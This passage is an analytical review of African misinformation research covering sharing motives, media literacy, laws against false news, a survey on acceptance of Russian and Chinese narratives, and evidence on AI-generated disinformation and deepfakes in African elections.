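The study found that most of this sharing was accidental, but the true proportion may be lower. Participants rated the article's accuracy only after deciding whether to share it, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have raised their rating to justify sharing it.

### Who should act

*Who is Responsible for Stopping the Spread of Misinformation?* (Tully, Madrid-Morales and colleagues, 2022) draws on 36 focus groups in six sub-Saharan African countries. Participants saw misinformation as a problem if it caused harm or could cause it, and thought that individuals and institutions shared responsibility for stopping it. This is compatible with the 2018 survey, in which respondents gave the public the most responsibility but could also assign some to companies and governments.

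The emphasis on harm helps explain why people share stories they doubt. Some Zambian students in the earlier focus groups defended fake news because it made boring news interesting and got people talking. To persuade someone who considers a story harmless, a fact-check may have to show who the story could hurt as well as that it is false.

In *Engaging and Disengaging with Political Disinformation*, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2025) held focus groups with young South Africans and found that those who wanted to act against false content often faced an awkward choice. Much of the false content these students saw on WhatsApp came from family members. Most ignored it, partly because older relatives would tell them they were too young to know better. Some corrected their relatives, and one student had blocked family members and phoned them instead.

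People who ignore a false message don't spread it, but they also don't correct it for the rest of the group. The researchers point out that the students' lack of interest in politics may likewise limit the spread of false political stories while leaving them unchallenged.

Professionals and the public may have different problems in mind when they talk about misinformation. For *Exploring Audience Agency in Countering Misinformation* (2025), Madrid-Morales, Tully and colleagues interviewed 41 media professionals and policy experts and 50 social media users in Kenya and Senegal in 2021. The professionals mostly talked about false news and politics, while the users talked about fake job adverts, phishing and other scams, including one in which somebody lost 70,000 Kenyan shillings. Part of the difference may be due to the interviewers using different questions for the two groups and asking professionals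 about their work. But the young South Africans also gave scams as examples. The 2018 survey asked only about political stories, so it missed much of what people regard as misinformation.

The interviews with users suggest a more varied audience than the one some professionals called ignorant or gullible. The researchers describe an "engaged" group who checked sources, a "detached" group who ignored doubtful information, and an "analogue" group, often older and more rural, who phoned people or listened to the radio for confirmation. Few users looked for fact-checks. One Senegalese trader could not read and relied on his children to read WhatsApp messages aloud. A correction on the radio might reach him, but an online verification course would do little for him.

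### Teaching people to doubt

Teaching people to recognise misinformation should help if most false stories spread because people believe them, but it may also lead people to distrust accurate news. In *Cynical or Critical Media Consumers?*, Madrid-Morales and Wasserman (2025) found this problem while testing teaching materials from Africa Check. Educators at eight South African universities each gave one lecture, and the researchers then held focus groups with 77 students and interviewed six educators.

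Some students said they now compared outlets and asked who had published a story and why. Others could not name a source they trusted, or had stopped following the news. A student at the University of KwaZulu-Natal had assumed that established media told the truth "until we started learning about it".

One lecture probably did not cause all this distrust. The researchers did not measure trust beforehand or compare the students with others who had missed the lecture, and they make no causal claim. Some students blamed their distrust on party politics, the pandemic or biased coverage. The study shows that cynicism is a risk teachers should watch for, but it does not show how often lessons produce it.

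Madrid-Morales and Wasserman recommend teaching with examples of good journalism as well as fakes, using local cases and training teachers. Students wanted lessons to begin early and to cover scams; one had lost 4,000 rand after trying to start trading. Most wanted the lessons to be part of the compulsory school subject "life orientation", though some said pupils treated it as a free period.

Teaching people to spot fakes addresses only part of the problem, however. The Zambian student who would share the rice story as a precaution already knew it might be false. That student needs practice weighing the harm of a false warning, and a quick way to check whether a warning is true. The people in the COVID-19 survey who wanted others to help them verify posts could learn to ask someone before forwarding a post to a whole group.

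### Laws against false news

All but one of the Nigerian students in the 2019–2020 focus groups supported a law against fake news, even if it restricted personal freedoms. They worried that political falsehoods could inflame ethnic tensions. Elsewhere, undergraduates tended to oppose tougher laws and postgraduates to favour them. The Nigerian responses show that people who value accurate news may accept restrictions on speech, but they don't measure national opinion, since the country's graduate group had only five members.

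People's motives for sharing make laws against spreading false information hard to write. A law that punished anyone who passed on false information would apply to a mother warning her family about a vaccine and to a Zimbabwean forwarding a joke about the president. A law that required proof of intent to mislead would spare them, but prosecutors would have to prove what someone believed when they forwarded a message. Governments could also use either law selectively against critics. Madrid-Morales, Tully and colleagues note that Kenya and Senegal have already responded to misinformation with harsher laws that limit free speech.

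*Stakeholder perceptions of regulatory responses to misinformation in Kenya and Senegal* (Mudavadi et al., 2024), based on 46 interviews, places regulation alongside fact-checking and media literacy in a long-term strategy. Punishing ordinary sharers would also leave many of the original producers unpunished. Madrid-Morales, Tully and colleagues argue that political and economic elites tend to be the main sources of misinformation, and that blaming audiences draws attention away from them. Where those elites also write the laws, they have little reason to write laws that would punish them.

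## Foreign narratives and AI-generated content, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Wasserman and Madrid-Morales turned to strategic narratives, the accounts of world events that states promote to serve their interests. Between 14 November and 8 December that year, they and Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University surveyed 4,613 internet users in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia. *The geopolitics of disinformation* (Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Ahmed, 2024) reports that respondents' views of the United States, China and Russia were linked to whether they accepted Russian and Chinese narratives, but that following Russian or Chinese news was not consistently linked to acceptance. The three also wrote a version for general readers, *Chinese and Russian disinformation flourishes in some African countries*.

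### The four statements

The researchers took a list of narratives from think-tank reports and asked specialists which were most prevalent. They chose two that Russia's government favours and two that China's favours. Respondents rated each from 1 (definitely not true) to 4 (definitely true). These are the average ratings, adjusted for age, gender and education:

| Statement (shortened) | Favoured by | Angola | Ethiopia | South Africa | Zambia |
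|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's expansion led to the war in Ukraine | Russia | 2.90 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Sanctions on Russia are the main cause of the food and energy crises | Russia | 2.90 | 2.91 | 3.07 | 2.91 |
| Foreign forces organised the 2019 Hong Kong protests | China | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| A war in Taiwan would be the fault of the US | China | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.47 | 2.32 |

The researchers expected the most support in South Africa, then the only African member of BRICS, alongside Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africans stood out on sanctions, but Ethiopians were more willing to blame the US for a war in Taiwan, and South Africa's average on NATO was slightly below those of Angola and Zambia.

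The sample was young and, as in 2018, mostly urban and well educated. It therefore doesn't represent whole populations, but it includes people whom foreign social media campaigns can reach.

Respondents had no "don't know" option, so a Zambian who had never heard of the Hong Kong protests still had to call a statement about them probably true or probably not. Agreement always counted as support for Russia or China, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would look like supporters. The researchers could have checked for this tendency by including a statement that the US or France favours, or one that is plainly true.

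### Foreign media and worldview

The researchers measured media exposure by asking respondents which of ten news organisations they had got news from in the past seven days. The list included the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, the Chinese outlets CGTN and China Daily, and the American outlets CNN and Voice of America. Respondents also said which social and traditional media they had used for news. The researchers multiplied the two sets of answers to get separate scores for, for example, Russian outlets on social media and Russian outlets on traditional media. However, someone who watched RT on television and read local news on Facebook would score on both, even if they had never seen RT on Facebook.

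To measure worldview, the researchers asked respondents whether the influence of the US, China and Russia on their country was positive or negative, and whether each power was a partner, a competitor or an enemy. They averaged the two answers into a score from 0 to 1 for each power.

They then used regression to relate these scores to the rating of each statement, holding constant factors such as age, education, country and interest in politics. Each number below is the estimated change in the four-point rating when a score rises by one. An asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01).

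| Statement | Favourable view of the US | Favourable view of Russia or China | Russian or Chinese outlets, social media | Russian or Chinese outlets, traditional media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | −0.32* | 0.37* | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sanctions | −0.14* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Hong Kong | −0.14* | 0.16* | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Taiwan | −0.65* | 0.26* | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The most consistent result was that people with a better opinion of the US were less likely to accept any of the four statements. The link was strongest for the statement about Taiwan, but accepting that statement means blaming the US, so to some extent the researchers measured the same attitude twice.

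Few respondents used Chinese or Russian media, so the estimates of these outlets' effects are imprecise. The results are therefore weaker evidence than the popular article suggests, where the researchers write that these media had "no effect" on support for the narratives. For Russian outlets on social media and the NATO statement, the estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.20, so the 95% range runs from about −0.29 to 0.49. The true figure could be zero, or larger than the one for views of Russia.

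Foreign media might also influence people by changing how they see the country behind the outlet. In an earlier survey in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, Madrid-Morales and Wasserman found that people who used Chinese media viewed China more favourably. If the media caused those views, and the views then made people accept Chinese narratives, a regression that holds views of China constant would hide the media's influence.

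Much Russian messaging also reaches Africans without RT or Sputnik. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that local influencers adapt messages from a network of key accounts to their own country. Another pointed out that a post in Bambara by a Malian civil rights group doesn't look like the work of a Russian official. Someone who hears the NATO argument this way would find no matching option in the survey's list of outlets.

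The Ethiopian figures also seem to contain a mistake. The journal article gives Ethiopians an average score of 0.84 for their view of the US, well above South Africans' 0.75. Yet in the popular article, Madrid-Morales and colleagues report that 33% of Ethiopians called the US an enemy and 65% thought its influence was negative. With those answers, the average could not exceed about 0.62. The Ethiopian score for Russia is 0.51, so someone may have switched the two figures. An error in the table alone would not affect the regressions, but an error in the data would affect a quarter of the sample.

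Even if the data are right, worldview explains only a little of the variation in answers. The whole model accounts for 12% of it on Taiwan, 8% on NATO and 3% on sanctions. A single survey also can't show whether dislike of the US leads people to accept these statements or the other way round.

### Disinformation or disputed opinion?

Other websites, including one in Namibia, republished the popular article by Madrid-Morales and colleagues with its headline claim that disinformation "flourishes". In it, the researchers write that most people believed common Russian and Chinese narratives. More than 70% of respondents did think the two Russian statements were probably or definitely true, but the Chinese statements did not have majority support in every country. Only three in ten Zambians blamed the US for a possible war in Taiwan, and more than half of respondents accepted the statement about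 Hong Kong only in South Africa and Ethiopia.

The researchers also describe Angola and Zambia as more resistant to foreign narratives, and say that Angola's old ties with Russia did not lead to strong support for Russian narratives. But both countries had the highest average ratings for the NATO statement.

A more basic objection is that some of the statements are not plainly false. Whether the war in Ukraine is a consequence of NATO's expansion depends on how one weighs several causes, and some Western scholars, notably the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, have long blamed the expansion. The Taiwan statement assigns blame for a war that hasn't happened, so no fact-checker could settle it. The sanctions statement is easier to test, because economists can compare the effects of sanctions with those of the war. The Hong Kong statement is the most factual, because it concerns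 whether foreign forces organised the protests.

The researchers partly anticipate this objection. In the journal article, Madrid-Morales and colleagues call the boundary between strategic narratives and disinformation "blurry", and they define strategic disinformation narratives broadly, to include those that mislead or distort facts. In the popular article, they write that some strategic narratives are true and some are false, but also that fact-checkers have shown that the two Russian statements are untrue.

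A government can use a defensible opinion to mislead, for example by blaming NATO to draw attention away from its own decision to invade. But a Zambian who agrees that NATO's expansion led to the war has not necessarily been misled. The survey is better evidence of sympathy with Russian and Chinese positions than of successful deception. The researchers come close to this reading when they suggest that support for the narratives may be a response to decades of American intervention, not a result of influence operations.

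The researchers argue that fact-checking and media literacy are unlikely to succeed on their own against narratives that draw on long-held attitudes. Fact-checking may not even be possible when a statement is a matter of opinion.

### What the researchers have said about AI

None of the surveys described here measured AI-generated content. The first two predate the wide use of AI tools for making text and images, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the four-country survey.

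In March 2025 Wasserman spoke about AI as a danger in a talk called "Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Disinformation", according to Stellenbosch University's *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025* (2025). He proposed regulation, investigative journalism, media literacy and academic research as remedies, much as he and others do for older kinds of misinformation.

Wasserman directs Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, which the university reports has received more than 20 million rand from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The money funds a three-year partnership across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Its subjects include the responsible use of generative AI, according to the university's *CINIA convenes IDRC partner's summit to strengthen information integrity* (2026). These are plans for research,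 and there are no findings about AI yet.

Wasserman's earlier project on information disorder also published articles about AI, but they were by colleagues such as Scott Timcke of the think tank Research ICT Africa. In a 2024 interview for Derome, in *Disinformation in Africa*, Wasserman stressed older causes. He traced Africans' mistrust of even independent media to colonial and state control of the press, and linked recurring false messages to local social issues.

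Madrid-Morales has concentrated on foreign states. In September 2025 he told a British parliamentary committee about the growing presence of Russian and Chinese media in Africa and urged Britain to support trusted journalism, according to the University of Sheffield's *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales provides oral evidence on disinformation* (2025).

Other writers go further and predict that AI will expose Africans to more falsehoods, change what they believe and make them doubt true reports. The studies by Wasserman, Madrid-Morales and their colleagues are relevant to each of these predictions, though they were not designed to test them.

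### Cheaper and more local falsehoods

Gerhäusser and Schwikowski (2025) point out in *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections* that AI lets people make fake videos and audio at home for free. AI can also translate a message into many languages and reword it for different groups. If false content costs less to make and sounds more local, people will probably see more of it.

African governments and their supporters have already used AI in this way. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated images, videos, voices and music promoting Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea. Former officials and pro-government accounts amplified some of this content. The paper also cites a report on a network of X accounts that used AI to support Rwanda's government.

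In these cases people ran the campaigns and used AI as a tool. Schroeder and colleagues are more worried about "swarms", groups of AI agents that maintain lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together in the near future, with AI producing content in volume and translating it, while people provide local knowledge and credibility.

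AI-made content also still seems to be a small part of the problem. Paradigm Initiative's *Africa Facing Down Disinformation* (2026), a study of six countries in West and Central Africa, describes the use of AI-generated content about kidnapping and banditry in Nigeria as "slow, but growing". Doctored or reused images and recordings were more common. The report also lists 14 false, misleading or disputed claims from Ghana and Cameroon, only one of which involved an alleged deepfake. In a typical example, Ghanaians blamed illegal mining for the death of an elephant in a photo that came from Brazil. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common AI fakes are, and fact-checkers may miss the most convincing ones.

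Reporting on elections supports the same conclusion. Researchers at DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, concluded that generative AI played only a limited role in South Africa's 2024 election. The same month, they reported that fake Cameroonian news sites were spreading pro-Russian content with AI-generated voiceovers. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the South African finding is a poor guide to the next election.

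The earlier surveys give some reason to doubt that more content will greatly increase exposure. Russia and China have invested heavily in media for Africans, yet few people in the four-country survey used their outlets. New falsehoods must also compete for people's limited time with everything else on their phones. Paradigm Initiative found that a Nigerian state television video about kidnapping had only 58 views on YouTube, while a private station's report on an attack by bandits had over a million.

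AI may help foreign campaigns publish in languages that RT and CGTN do not cover. Neither Russian nor Chinese media produced content in Amharic, for instance, but a campaign can now use a model to write it. Schroeder and colleagues caution that AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes fakes easier to notice. The same weakness also makes it harder for platforms to detect false content in those languages.

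Low internet access also limits how far AI content can spread directly. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But those online include journalists, teachers and politicians, who can pass a false story on to people who are offline.

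Repeating the 2018 survey would not settle whether exposure to fake news has increased. So many Nigerians reported regular exposure in 2018 that their answers could hardly show an increase. People might also report more fakes because they have heard about AI, or fewer because they no longer recognise them.

### More content and changed beliefs

The prediction that AI will change beliefs needs more evidence, because people can see a false story without believing it. *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, a commentary from the Institute for Security Studies, argues that AI lets autocrats spread self-serving illusions. DiResta (2026) is more cautious in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

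The four-country survey supports this caution. If people accept narratives largely because of how they already see the US, producing more of the same narratives may win over few people who see it differently. Timcke similarly told Derome that he had yet to see evidence that highly partisan videos transform people's beliefs. He thinks they mostly confirm what people already think.

However, the survey tested short, plain statements, not realistic videos or messages written for a particular group. Someone who likes the US might reject a sentence blaming it for a war but believe a fake recording of an American general. In the 2020 survey, many Kenyans who thought the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory still did not believe the obscure outlet's post about a scientist's arrest, but a more convincing fake might have persuaded some of them. AI can also easily remove the poor editing and odd layout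 that helped focus group participants recognize the political story as fake.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. In an experiment, readers did not find the articles less credible. These findings suggest that AI can increase output without an obvious loss of quality, but not that the articles changed anyone's mind.

A false story can also have an effect without persuading anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) describe how Clemson University researchers tracked a Russian campaign's fabricated stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. According to research that Schroeder and colleagues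 cite, Ethiopia's government does something similar at home, using paid activists and influencers to keep attention on its preferred subjects.

The research on sharing fits this account better than it fits mass persuasion, since some people pass on posts they doubt, for instance to start a discussion. An AI-made video could spread the same way among people who suspect it is fake. The four-country survey did not measure what people talked about or searched for, so it can't show whether foreign campaigns succeed in this way.

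### Doubt about true reports

If people know that anyone can fake a video, they may stop believing real ones, and politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. In *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, Benabid (2026) argues that AI-made disinformation worsens existing divisions and undermines trust in information.

Something similar happened before Ghana's 2024 election. Paradigm Initiative reports that government supporters claimed that authentic footage of their vice-presidential candidate making a promise to small-scale miners was fake. Elsewhere in the report, it lists his campaign team's claim that a video of his remarks on illegal mining was a deepfake, and describes the video's authenticity as contested. If this is the same video, the two accounts conflict, and it is unclear whether the footage was real. Either way, the campaign could use the existence of deepfakes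 to cast doubt on embarrassing evidence.

The 2018 survey is only weak evidence of a wider loss of trust, because the researchers linked exposure to fake news with distrust only in South Africa and could not tell which came first. Nigerians' high trust in news also suggests that distrust is not inevitable.

The study of university lectures on misinformation is more worrying, because some students could not name any source they trusted afterwards. Derome also reports that some experts fear warnings about fake news could lower confidence in the media generally. Warnings about deepfakes could do the same if they teach people only that any video might be false.

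In the four-country survey, people who saw a greater risk of foreign interference in their elections were more likely to accept all four Russian and Chinese narratives, so suspicion does not necessarily protect people either. Some may have been thinking of American interference, in which case their suspicion and their acceptance of the narratives had the same source.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a book that Wasserman and Madrid-Morales edited and a 2026 article they wrote with Gregory Gondwe and Melissa Tully, but cite neither the 2018 survey nor the four-country one. Paradigm Initiative's report does not mention the two researchers. The predictions about AI therefore don't rest on their survey results. The surveys could not have helped much with this last prediction, because researchers have to show people true reports to find out whether they doubt them. The 2020 survey used only hoaxes,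 and the 2022 survey used only narratives that Russia or China favours. A Kenyan who rejected every COVID-19 post may have been good at spotting fakes or may simply have disbelieved everything.
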